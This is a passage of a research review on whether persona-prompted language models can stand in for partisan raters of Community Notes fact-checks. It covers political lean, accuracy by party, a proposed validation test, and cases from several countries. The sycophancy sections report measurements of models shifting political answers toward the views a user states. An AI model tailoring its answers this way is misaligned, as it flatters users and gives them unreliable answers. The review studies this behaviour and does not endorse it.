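In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. For the voters, they used 46 policy questions, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and healthcare, from a 2022 survey of 60,000 people. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter, with no party specified, and to support or oppose each policy. They then placed people and models on the single scale that explained the most variation in their answers (32%).

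Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this line and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat, while the least liberal models, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Leaving out the instruction to pretend changed the answers only moderately.

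For about half of the combinations of model and issue, the model's position was more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. For about 3%, it was more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between the two parties on gun control, immigration and taxes. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

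Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance of each person's or model's 46 answers. The variance is 1 for an even mix and 0 when all the answers are on one side. The median voter scored 0.79, which corresponds to about 73% of answers on one side. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82%, and strong partisans averaged 0.61. A model that is supposed to be an unspecified voter is therefore about as consistent as a strong partisan.

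These defaults affect a simulated rater only if they persist after the model is assigned an identity. They did in a test from *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), which told GPT-4o that it was both a Democrat who wanted more government services and a Republican who wanted fewer. Averaged over both orders of the identities, the model still favored Democratic traits (+2.03) over Republican ones (−1.56). The two identities roughly cancel out in this prompt, so the default determines the result. The default may have much less influence when a prompt assigns only one identity.

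### Moving toward a stated identity

Models also adapt their answers to the person asking, which is called sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured it in GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, and changed only a short opening in which the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. For 30 of the most divisive questions, they also had each model name the answer the asker wanted to hear.

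| Stated asker | Questions where the model's answer was closer to Democrats' | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker was a Republican, the models' answers moved closer to real Republicans' answers by 0.060 to 0.092, depending on the model, on a Wasserstein distance scale with a maximum of 1. When the asker was a Democrat, they moved closer to real Democrats' answers by only 0.003 to 0.017.

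Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as accommodation. When they asked the models to describe an unidentified asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, and the models mostly picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. If so, the usual test already includes an imagined liberal asker, and telling the model that the asker is liberal changes little. They also point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right when the asker was a Republican (a correlation of 0.80). If those models had a fixed ideology, they should have moved least.

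A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that the models had more room to move right. At the midpoints of the table's ranges, the Democratic asker raised the share from about 74% to 89%, nearly 60% of the way to 100%, while the Republican asker lowered it to 29%, just over 60% of the way to zero. The two shifts are almost equal relative to the available room. The Wasserstein figures have a similar limit, because a model that already gives the typical Democratic answer can't get closer to Democrats. The correlation of 0.80 also fits this explanation, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, and it comes from only six models.

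Their test of other askers also casts doubt on the idea that an imagined academic asker produces most of the lean. On the 30 divisive questions, describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. Models therefore adapt to the asker, but much of the default lean remains when the asker is an ordinary member of the public.

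A larger shift also did not produce a closer match. The models were closer to Democrats on 85% to 93% of the questions when the asker was a Democrat, but closer to Republicans on only 57% to 86% when the asker was a Republican. This did not test simulated raters, because the opening described the person asking but did not tell the model to answer as that person.

Identity can also affect answers differently from opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested their effects separately in 13 models. Each model commented on short news items that contained evidence for both sides. The prompt could include a description of the user as one of nine political types, an opinion stated in the first person, both, or neither. Three language models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The researchers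 then measured the difference between how far each kind of information moved the scores to the right and how far it moved them to the left.

Kimi K2.5 had a difference of 15.8 for identity but −5.2 for opinion, meaning it moved away from users' stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B had 4.6 for identity and 10.3 for opinion. Across the 13 models, those that ranked higher on one measure tended to rank lower on the other, with a correlation of −0.76 between the rankings. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved to the right by almost 7 points. A simulated rater that behaved this way would misjudge conservatives who disagree with their party, who matter for bridging because they help some notes win support from both sides.

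More extreme labels did not always have a larger effect. Six of the models shifted less to the right when simulating "Faith and Flag" conservatives, the type furthest to the right, than when simulating committed conservatives. In some of these comments, the model wrote about the group as an outsider rather than as a member.

Fu and colleagues separately gave five models a political role, which is closer to persona prompting. The role strongly affected where a model's comments fell on the scale, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's information then moved them. A model with a conservative persona can therefore still be sycophantic toward the user, and a prompt that includes the developer's own views could bias the simulated ratings. However, the scores measure only political direction, not accuracy about any group. Language models also assigned these scores,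 and their ratings correlated at 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

### Accuracy for each party

In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) compared personas with real people on a questionnaire about moral values. He told open models such as Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B that they were "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative. The average squared error was 0.665 for liberals and 0.972 for conservatives. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.82 and 0.99 points on a 0-to-5 scale, so the models were less accurate for conservatives, but the gap is small compared with the error for either group.

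The Berkeley life-story experiments provide more evidence. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reports separate Wasserstein distances for Democrats and Republicans in 26 combinations of model and persona type. The table shows how often each party's simulated answers were closer to those of its real members.

| Survey | Democrats closer | Republicans closer | Tied |
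|---|---|---|---|
| Traits of each party (hostility) | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Willingness to undermine democracy | 12 | 14 | 0 |
| Warmth toward the other party, real and perceived | 22 | 3 | 1 |

Democrats have a clear overall advantage, although the 26 combinations are far from independent tests because they share models and human respondents. The advantage was most consistent with the interview life stories, the method that did best overall. With that method, simulated Democrats were closer to their human counterparts than simulated Republicans were in 13 of 15 comparisons, including four of the five on undermining democracy. In the hostility survey, the average distance with these stories was 0.090 for Democrats and 0.137 for Republicans. Enlarging the pool of stories also helped simulated Democrats most.

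A developer who looked only at effect sizes in the same survey would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the models simulated Republicans better. With interview life stories, the five base models reproduced 37% to 62% of the human hostility effect for Democrats and 50% to 69% for Republicans, and the Republican figure was higher in every model. However, this effect combines two sets of ratings, so it tests less directly how well a model simulates one party.

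These questionnaires did not ask people to rate texts, and the headline experiments add little evidence about which side is simulated better. The gaps that Hoq and Weninger report pool liberals with conservatives, so they don't show which group GPT-5.2 simulated better. In Feroz and Kunst's second experiment, the clearest mistake was predicting that liberals would dislike the rewritten headlines, which they didn't. One set of liberal news headlines isn't enough to show which side is harder to simulate, but the experiment is closer to rating notes than any of the questionnaires, and it gives no sign that conservatives are always harder.

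### Competing explanations

Preference training is a plausible cause. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 2022 voter questions. The finished versions were 2.9, 1.0 and 3.4 points further left, and all three scored near −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the center, but they may not have been moderate. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and a model with no coherent politics would also score near the center.

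This training probably explains much of the default lean, but it does not explain the difference in accuracy well. Five of the six models that Kang and colleagues tested were base models, and most of their results were more accurate for Democrats. GPT-4o, the only model tested that had preference training, simulated Republicans more accurately than Democrats in two of the three surveys. It also used a different kind of prompt, so the result does not show that the training helped.

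The original training text could explain a difference that already exists in base models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites Ceron and colleagues, who classified the political content in English training data and found that most of it leaned left. The smaller share of right-leaning text could still be more than enough for a model to learn from. The proportion of its information about conservatives that comes from their opponents may matter more.

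Partisans can differ greatly in how accurately they judge the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 252 Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but Democrats estimated their average at 2.16. The 248 Democrats averaged 4.15, and Republicans estimated 3.96. A model that learned about Republicans mainly from Democrats would underestimate their average by more than a point and a half, while one that learned about Democrats mainly from Republicans would be off by about 0.2 points. These are human estimates on one subject, and the difference in accuracy might be smaller or reversed on others.

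A group can seem harder to simulate because its members vary more. In the same data, the standard deviation was 1.06 among Republicans and 0.77 among Democrats. A model that gave every Republican 3.73 and every Democrat 4.15 would match both averages exactly, but if real answers were roughly normally distributed, the Wasserstein distance would be about 0.85 for Republicans and 0.61 for Democrats. Since simulated partisans usually vary too little, this effect could explain part of the Democratic advantage in other surveys. Differences among the people themselves would also fit the Swiss experiment, where right-wing candidates remained harder to predict even after the researchers had reversed every answer.

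Adding randomness would not solve this problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that noisier answers did not make simulated publics realistic, whereas stable differences between people in the same party helped. A simulated Republican who cares about the environment should show that concern on every question about it, not on a random selection of them.

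The evidence suggests that models crudely stereotype both sides, not mainly conservatives. In the party-placement tests by Jeoung and colleagues, all six models gave more weight to distinctive answers when placing the Democratic Party on election-survey issues than when placing the Republican Party. GPT-4's weights were 3.37 for the Democratic Party and −0.08 for the Republican Party. The weights varied so much from question to question that the ranking is uncertain, and placing a party is a different task from simulating its voters. The second headline experiment contains another sign of stereotyping. All six models predicted that the rewrites would work better on readers who identified strongly with their political side, but Feroz and Kunst found no such difference among real readers.

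Having more room to move explains why a Republican label shifts a model's answers further than a Democratic one, but not whether the resulting answers are accurate. The explanations that bear on accuracy have different consequences for a bridging score. If Republicans only seem harder to simulate because they vary more, their simulated average can still be right, and so can the note intercept. If a model has instead learned how Democrats picture Republicans, the average is wrong. Simulated Republicans would then reject notes about the environment that real Republicans accept, and notes that both sides support would score too low. An assistant's default approval of calm, well-sourced text would push the same ratings up, so the two errors could partly cancel on some notes and leave large mistakes on others.

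## Whether simulated raters recover the pattern of disagreement in fact-check ratings

To find out whether these errors matter for Community Notes, a researcher could run its scoring model on simulated ratings and check whether it finds the same divisions as in human ratings. The test would have five steps:

1. Choose a few thousand notes with at least 100 human ratings each, all written after the language model's training data ends. X publishes the ratings and verdicts, so a model could otherwise have read the results.
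2. Have simulated left- and right-leaning raters rate every note on the usual three-option scale.
3. Fit the Community Notes formula to the simulated ratings alone. Its penalties pull notes with few ratings more strongly toward zero, so each note needs as many simulated ratings as human ones.
4. Fit the same formula to the human ratings alone. The left may come out as positive in one fit and negative in the other, so reverse one of them if necessary.
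5. Compare the two sets of note factors, which show which side preferred each note, and the two sets of note intercepts, which largely decide what X displays.

As a benchmark, the researcher randomly splits the human raters into two halves, fits the model to each, and measures how well the results agree. The simulation succeeds if its results agree with those from one half about as well as the other half's do.

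The simulation also has to outperform simpler predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.54 between a note's left–right position and its author's, so anyone who knows the author's rating history can predict note factors fairly well without simulating raters. A note's topic also helps predict whether it is published, since X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration. The researcher should therefore also compare notes within the same topic.

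The results for factors and intercepts can differ, and each combination would mean something else:

| Note factors | Note intercepts | What the simulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Predict both who objects and which notes have broad appeal |
| Match | Differ | Predict who objects, but not which notes pass |
| Differ | Match | Recognize broadly popular notes, but not who objects to the rest |
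| Match only across topics | Match only across topics | Recognize divisive subjects, but not the notes that overcome the division |

Checking only whether the simulation predicts X's verdicts would miss the failure in the third row. In an earlier one-axis refit, Andreou and Sirivianos found that note intercepts alone separated published notes from rejected ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.993), while note factors alone did no better than guessing (AUC 0.44). A simulator could therefore predict verdicts very well without predicting which side dislikes a note.

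Differences in who sees each note can also distort the human results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. To address this distortion, it reran the scoring algorithm using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The same restriction would help here when a post has several notes.

### The closest existing tests

No published study appears to have run this test with persona prompts. Truong and colleagues fitted the Community Notes model to artificial ratings that did not come from a language model. The Supernotes jury predicts real contributors' ratings fairly well, but it takes their positions from the human data, so it does not have to recover them.

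*GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on whether a model can judge a note's overall helpfulness. It describes a system that identifies what information a post and its existing notes lack, searches the web for it and writes a new note. GPT-5.2 rated notes for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed moderately with human ratings of the same 300 notes (rank correlation 0.449).

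The human ratings came from two evaluators with research experience and a working knowledge of US politics, not from Community Notes contributors. The two evaluators rated notes on different posts, so the data can't show how well two people would have agreed. GPT-5.2 also received, as a reference, a human-written note that X had rated helpful.

On posts that already had notes, the model rated GitSearch only slightly higher than a simplified version of Supernotes, with averages of 3.22 and 3.13. The evaluators found a much larger difference in their own sample of posts, where they gave the two systems 3.87 and 3.14 and preferred GitSearch in 81% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues suggest that comparing notes with a reference undervalues those that make the same correction with different wording and sources. The model also gave each note a single rating from no particular political viewpoint,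 so its ratings contain no information about who would disagree.

### Human raters disagree along two axes

A simulator would have to reproduce a pattern of human disagreement that is more complicated than left against right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model with two numbers for each rater and each note instead of one. They used 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes, from the data X released on June 14, 2026.

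To test how many axes the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings, fitted models with up to three axes to the rest, and predicted the hidden ratings. By then X had replaced the June data with a smaller release, so this comparison used 55.7 million ratings from July.

They also tested whether the second axis reflects a lasting viewpoint or just the subject of a note. They first estimated each rater's position without using notes about COVID or Ukraine. Then they held those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each topic to place that topic's notes, and predicted the other half. The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) on the scale from 0 to 1.

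| Ratings predicted | No axes | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of all ratings | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| COVID and vaccines, with positions from other topics | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.271 | Not tested |
| Ukraine and Russia, with positions from other topics | 0.383 | 0.352 | 0.282 | Not tested |

Across all topics, the second axis reduces the error about a quarter as much as the first does, and the third hardly helps. On COVID and Ukraine, the second axis helps more than the first. When the researchers shuffled the raters' second-axis positions, the improvement disappeared. How someone rates notes on other subjects therefore helps predict how they will rate a note on vaccines, even after accounting for their left–right position.

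Andreou and Sirivianos still had an easier task than a simulator would, because they used human ratings to place the COVID and Ukraine notes, while a simulator would have to place a new note from its text alone.

A researcher who finds a second axis in simulated ratings should check whether it improves predictions of hidden ratings and whether it places notes where the human one does. Finding the axis is not enough to pass the test, because a two-axis model can produce one from random data. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled all the ratings at random, the two-axis model still attributed half of the variation in note positions to each axis, although it predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no axes.

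People with at least 50 ratings form two fairly distinct camps on the left–right axis but are spread continuously along the second axis. Even on the first axis, the human pattern may not represent ordinary partisans, because the most active 1% of raters supplied 23.1% of the ratings and the top 10% supplied 61.5%. An accurate persona of a typical Republican could therefore fail to reproduce a pattern created largely by a small group of frequent raters.

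### Notes that cross the political divide but fail on the second axis

The second axis also predicts which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that least divided left and right, and grouped them by distance from the center of the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of the group nearest the center and 11.7% of the group furthest from it. With no minimum number of ratings, the figures were 45.8% and 2.7%, but that contrast is exaggerated because notes far from the center also get fewer ratings.

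The one-axis model may not be the reason X rejects these notes. Their average intercept falls as disagreement on the second axis grows, and it falls by about as much when the model has two axes. Under the current rule, X would not publish them with a two-axis model either, and some may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis model does lose the information that people at one end of the second axis find them helpful.

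Andreou and Sirivianos call the second axis institutional trust, meaning trust in bodies such as public health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. They chose the name because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its center, while notes about immigration and cryptocurrency lie near it. They also cite a cross-country comparison in which X's single factor partly tracks criticism of elites. But they have no direct measure of anyone's trust in institutions, and they give several reasons for caution:

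- The second axis in the test on unseen topics may not be the same one. It correlated about equally weakly, at 0.26 in size, with each of the two main axes.
- Part of the axis may reflect leniency, or a difference between moderates and people at either political extreme. Together these explain 9.6% of the variation in second-axis positions among people with at least 50 ratings.
- Part of it may be regional or linguistic. The groups that X assigns by region, country or language explain 7.1% of the variation.
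- The keyword search behind the topic labels used mostly English terms and classified only 21% of the notes.

The evidence for a second axis is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for what it means.

### What "left" and "right" leave out

A simulator that receives only the words "left" and "right" has no input that represents the second axis. Suppose it gives note n an expected rating of L_n from every left-leaning rater and R_n from every right-leaning rater. If the rater factor is −1 for the left and +1 for the right, the usual note intercept (the two sides' average minus the baseline) and a note factor of (R_n − L_n)/2 fit the expected ratings exactly, so a second axis could explain only random noise.

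Whether the omission affects the score depends on what the model assumes about each side. Suppose a note about vaccines cites a public health agency. On each side, half the people trust the agency and find the note helpful, and the other half do neither. The table uses the simplified formula with a baseline of 0.3.

| | People | Simulated raters who all trust the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Left, trusts the agency | 1 | 1 |
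| Left, distrusts it | 0 | 1 |
| Right, trusts the agency | 1 | 1 |
| Right, distrusts it | 0 | 1 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A simulator that gave both sides the correct average of 0.5 would still produce the correct intercept of 0.20 and miss only the reason for the disagreement. But the label "conservative" does not specify how much a person trusts health agencies, so the model has to supply that. If it simulates partisans who all trust the agency, the intercept rises to 0.70 and the note passes easily. The partisan gap is zero in both columns, so checking it would not reveal the error.

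A jury that represents each person by a single learned position has much the same problem. Supernotes also gives its network each person's leniency, but this could supply only a small part of the missing information, given the 9.6% figure above.

For a rater-history model, the obvious remedy is to supply both of the rater's positions. For a persona, a developer could add a sentence about trust in institutions, with versions for several levels of trust because the human axis is continuous. The learned position works whatever the axis means, whereas the added sentence helps only if the axis is about trust.

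Party labels may also exaggerate the disagreement they do represent, since profiles explain far too much of the variation in simulated survey answers. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same problem in four models, which inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold in one task. If the same happens with note ratings, the left–right axis would explain simulated ratings much better than it explains human ones. A very good one-axis fit to simulated ratings would then be a warning sign, because that axis reduces the typical error in predicting human ratings only from 0.377 to 0.309.

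### The human ratings also change

A note's human score depends on when the researcher measures it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* examined ratings from the four hours before and after X first displayed each note. The number of ratings rose by 39% when notes were displayed, and by 90% for the notes that later disappeared. People who had usually agreed with the note's author rated it more favorably after display, while those who had usually disagreed rated it more critically.

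The usual opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings those people gave after display, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that polarized or strategic rating, more than poor quality, causes notes to disappear. The rerun is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because removing a note's most likely critics would tend to raise its score even if their criticism was fair.

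A simulated rater given only the post and the note will give the same rating before and after the note is displayed. If the test compares that rating with human ratings from both periods, some of the mismatch will come from people's reactions to the display, not from the simulator misreading the note. A fairer test would measure fidelity against the ratings made before display, then separately check whether the simulator predicts the note's final status. De and colleagues report that the status of AI-drafted collaborative notes locks after two weeks without changes, so the test could record it then.

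Contributors may also adjust their ratings to match the verdict they expect. In September 2022, the programme began scoring them on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdicts, and required newcomers to reach a minimum score before writing notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings before and after this change, mostly between June 2022 and May 2023. The share of raters on the smaller side of the political axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and their average distance from the centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413.

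Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after the change, ratings also became less dependent on viewpoint. The correlation between their ratings and how closely their positions matched those of the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The model's mean squared error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these changes as strategic conformity. They describe a contributor's rating as

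rating = ρ × private opinion + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

where ρ is the weight the person gives to their own opinion. If a conservative privately rates a note 0.2, expects the consensus to be 0.8 and has a ρ of 0.75, they will report 0.35. A persona that answered 0.2 would be right about the person's opinion but wrong about their rating. A rater-history model would learn to predict 0.35, which is more useful for predicting what X displays but less useful for finding out what conservatives think.

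The evidence for conformity is only suggestive. The programme opened to the wider public in November 2022, during the period of the comparison, and its definition of "helpful" became looser around the time of the change. Following the same 1,202 people removes the effect of new raters joining, but the notes they saw may still have been different. Whether or not conformity explains the change, a simulator that matched one year's ratings would not necessarily match another's.

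### Predicting raters and checking facts

A simulator could pass the recovery test and still reject accurate notes, because the test measures agreement with human raters. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) describes a case where raters failed to agree on a claim that was easy to check.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press feed had added votes for one group of candidates about a minute before it added votes for Pratt's group, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, an official in Trump's Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and called the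 claim false.

By June 10, contributors and AI programs had proposed 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Together, the posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one notes correctly refuted the claim, but none of the 60 reached "helpful" status. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, and a tracking tool classified nearly all the notes as lacking consensus rather than ratings. The consensus requirement also kept eight notes that defended the false claim from appearing.

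A simulated jury that gave the 51 accurate notes low scores would have predicted the human verdicts correctly. A jury that approved the notes because they were accurate would have been a better fact-checker but a worse simulation of the raters, and its approval would not be evidence that people on both sides accepted the notes. A developer therefore needs separate measures of how well the jury predicts people's ratings and whether the notes are true.

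The article attributes the deadlock to partisans motivated to believe the claim, but it does not break down the ratings by side. Distrust of official sources could also have contributed, since many notes cited the county's results. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, however, notes about elections divide raters almost entirely along the left–right axis, so the second axis is probably not the main explanation.

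The reasons raters give could help settle such questions. According to Li and colleagues, contributors can tag their ratings with reasons such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". A researcher could ask simulated raters to choose from the same tags and compare their choices with those of real contributors.

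## Simulating political divides outside the United States

A Democratic and a Republican persona can represent the main divide in American politics, but most countries have no equivalent pair. Several parties compete, and voters may divide over religion, region, language or attitudes to elites as well as left and right. Parties that agree on one issue often oppose each other on another. Political scientists who map legislators' votes therefore estimate the number of dimensions from the data, and Andreou and Sirivianos note that this number varies by legislature and period.

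Developers also have less research to draw on for other countries. Half of all studies of political polarization are about the United States, according to *Toward an integrated and globally equitable understanding of political polarization* (2026).

### A note that bridges one pair of parties and splits another

Suppose a country has a socialist, a liberal and a nationalist party. Socialists and liberals mostly agree about immigration, while socialists and nationalists mostly agree about pensions. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who would call each of three notes helpful, and the lowest group average for each of three possible juries.

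| Note | Socialists | Liberals | Nationalists | Jury of socialists and liberals | Jury of socialists and nationalists | Jury of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pensions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Flood warnings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A developer who wants one left-wing and one right-wing persona has to choose which party represents the right. The immigration note scores highest if the developer chooses the liberals, and the pensions note does if the developer chooses the nationalists. The flood note, the only one that most supporters of every party find helpful, scores highest only when the jury includes all three parties.

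Inferring a single line of disagreement from the ratings doesn't solve the problem. If most notes are about immigration, the line will put socialists and liberals at −1 and nationalists at +1. With a baseline of 0.3 and no penalties, the immigration note then has an intercept of 0.30 and fails. Because the line averages socialists' and liberals' ratings as one side, the pensions note has an intercept of 0.45 and passes, although 70% of liberals reject it.

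### Community Notes in 13 countries

How much this matters depends on whether X's single line follows the main political divide in each country. To test this, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, fitted the basic formula to 133 million ratings from all countries together and compared the note factors with three external political scales in 13 countries.

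To build the three scales, the researchers looked at which members of parliament people follow on X. The first scale is the direction that best explains who follows whom. The other two come from the Global Party Survey, in which experts rate parties on their left-right position and on how strongly the parties criticize elites and institutions. Contributors to Community Notes are anonymous, so the researchers could not place the raters on these scales. Instead, they tested whether the position of a post's author predicts the sign of the factor for each note on the post. The table gives the AUC for eight of the countries (guessing would score 0.50).

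| Country | Main divide in whom people follow | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Poland | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The first scale averages 0.81 across the 13 countries, so X's line follows each country's main divide fairly well. But that divide is not always between left and right. In Argentina, an author's attitude to elites predicts the side of the note much better than their left–right position, and in France the reverse is true. In Brazil, the two survey scales together reach only 0.77, so part of the divide there may concern something neither scale measures.

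The three American figures are identical, probably because any scale built from only two parties' positions ranks people in the same order. A developer who tested a simulator only on American data could not tell whether it had learned about left and right or about attitudes to elites.

The labels "left" and "right" can mislead in Poland. The survey's left–right scale is mainly economic, and the right-wing Law and Justice party supports several economically left-wing policies. X users whose profiles identify them as right-wing therefore fall on the left of the scale. A language model told only to answer as a right-wing Pole might wrongly express the economic views of an American Republican.

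The global fit may also bring American politics into other countries' results. Of the people who rated at least one Japanese note, 59.6% also rated an American one, while only 7.3% of those who rated an American note also rated a Japanese one. Ratings of American notes therefore help determine the positions of many people who rate Japanese notes. They would not affect the positions of simulated raters who saw only Japanese notes, so the line fitted to the simulated ratings might differ from X's even if each rating was accurate.

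Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could use only posts that still existed when they collected them, and users had deleted 33.4% of posts with a helpful note, compared with 15.1% of other posts with notes. The researchers could also place only users who follow at least three members of parliament. These users are probably more partisan than most, so the match could be weaker for everyone else.

Election figures suggest that American ratings may be a poor guide to how divisive a topic is elsewhere. Notes about the 2024 US presidential election reached "helpful" status less than half as often as notes in general over the same period (6.9% compared with 14.7%). For recent elections in Britain, France and Germany, the rate was about three quarters of the general rate.

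### Swiss lawmakers and their own parties' statements

A simulated rater can be based on a politician's record instead of a party label. Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues simulated 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties in an experiment described in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). The simulated lawmakers rated bridging statements intended to unite factions within their own party rather than different parties.

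The researchers built and used each agent in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini read votes, speeches and party documents from December 2003 to December 2023. It identified the conflicts at stake, such as public spending against austerity, and the people whom each policy would affect.
2. For each document, it listed specific policies and whether the lawmaker supported them, opposed them or abstained. If there was no vote, it inferred the position from a speech.
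3. The researchers merged policies with similar names, but only when the lawmaker's position and the affected people were the same. The result was a set of knowledge graphs, one per policy topic, which are networks linking documents, policies, votes and affected people.
4. When a new bill came up, the agent searched its graphs and wrote a statement of the lawmaker's position. The statement had to agree with the lawmaker's recorded vote, so the agent had to work out the reasons for the position but not which side the lawmaker took.

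The test covered 12 bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. GPT-4o-mini was trained on data up to October 2023, so it could not have learned the results.

A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as mediator and wrote four drafts of a party statement, each at most 200 tokens long. Every agent explained what a draft got right, omitted or distorted, and gave a one-sentence verdict. The researchers converted each verdict into a rating from 1 to 5 by measuring its similarity to reference sentences, because models that give a number directly tend to pick the middle of the scale. The mediator then used the feedback on the best-rated draft to write four more, and the process ran for five rounds.

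The researchers grouped lawmakers into factions based on their votes. A statement covered a faction if the faction's members rated it at least 3.75 on average. Its score was the share of factions it covered, regardless of their size, so a statement that covered two of four factions scored 0.5. The agents also rated the party's real press release on the bill for comparison.

The researchers then checked the agents against speeches. For each lawmaker and bill, GPT-4o-mini rated the party's press release twice, once from the agent's graphs and once from what the lawmaker had said about that bill in parliament. The table shows how strongly the two ratings correlate and how often, by each kind of rating, the generated statements clearly covered more factions than the press release.

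| Party | Better coverage, rated from graphs | Better coverage, rated from speeches | Correlation between the two ratings of press releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 bills | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP (liberals) | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Die Mitte (centre) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |

For the socially conservative Evangelical People's Party, the statements did better on 3 of 7 bills with graph ratings and 1 of 3 with speech ratings.

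The better coverage is not surprising, because the mediator revised its statements using the raters' feedback, while the press releases were written without it and also aimed to persuade voters. In the speech check, which is more informative about the agents, the match is weaker for the more conservative parties. Gudiño-Rosero proposes two explanations. Conservative attitudes may be more dispersed, which would leave more mixed evidence in the graphs. Right-leaning politicians may also describe and evaluate conditions more often, while left-leaning ones say what they want done, which is easier to classify as support or opposition. The thesis does not rule out that differences in the models' training data explain the weaker match.

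The first explanation works only if individual lawmakers' records are mixed, since greater differences between lawmakers would alone tend to raise the correlation. The Swiss People's Party's correlation could also be low because nearly all of its lawmakers agreed with its press releases, in which case their ratings would vary little and small errors would hide any relationship. The results do not follow a simple left–right order, because the FDP is usually placed to the right of Die Mitte but had a higher correlation.

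Berdoz and colleagues used models trained on survey answers and also found right-wing Swiss candidates harder to predict, so the pattern may be real. But the speech check compares two sets of model ratings, with none from the lawmakers themselves. It can show that the agents are inconsistent for some parties, but not that they are accurate for the rest.

### Accuracy by party in Europe and Brazil

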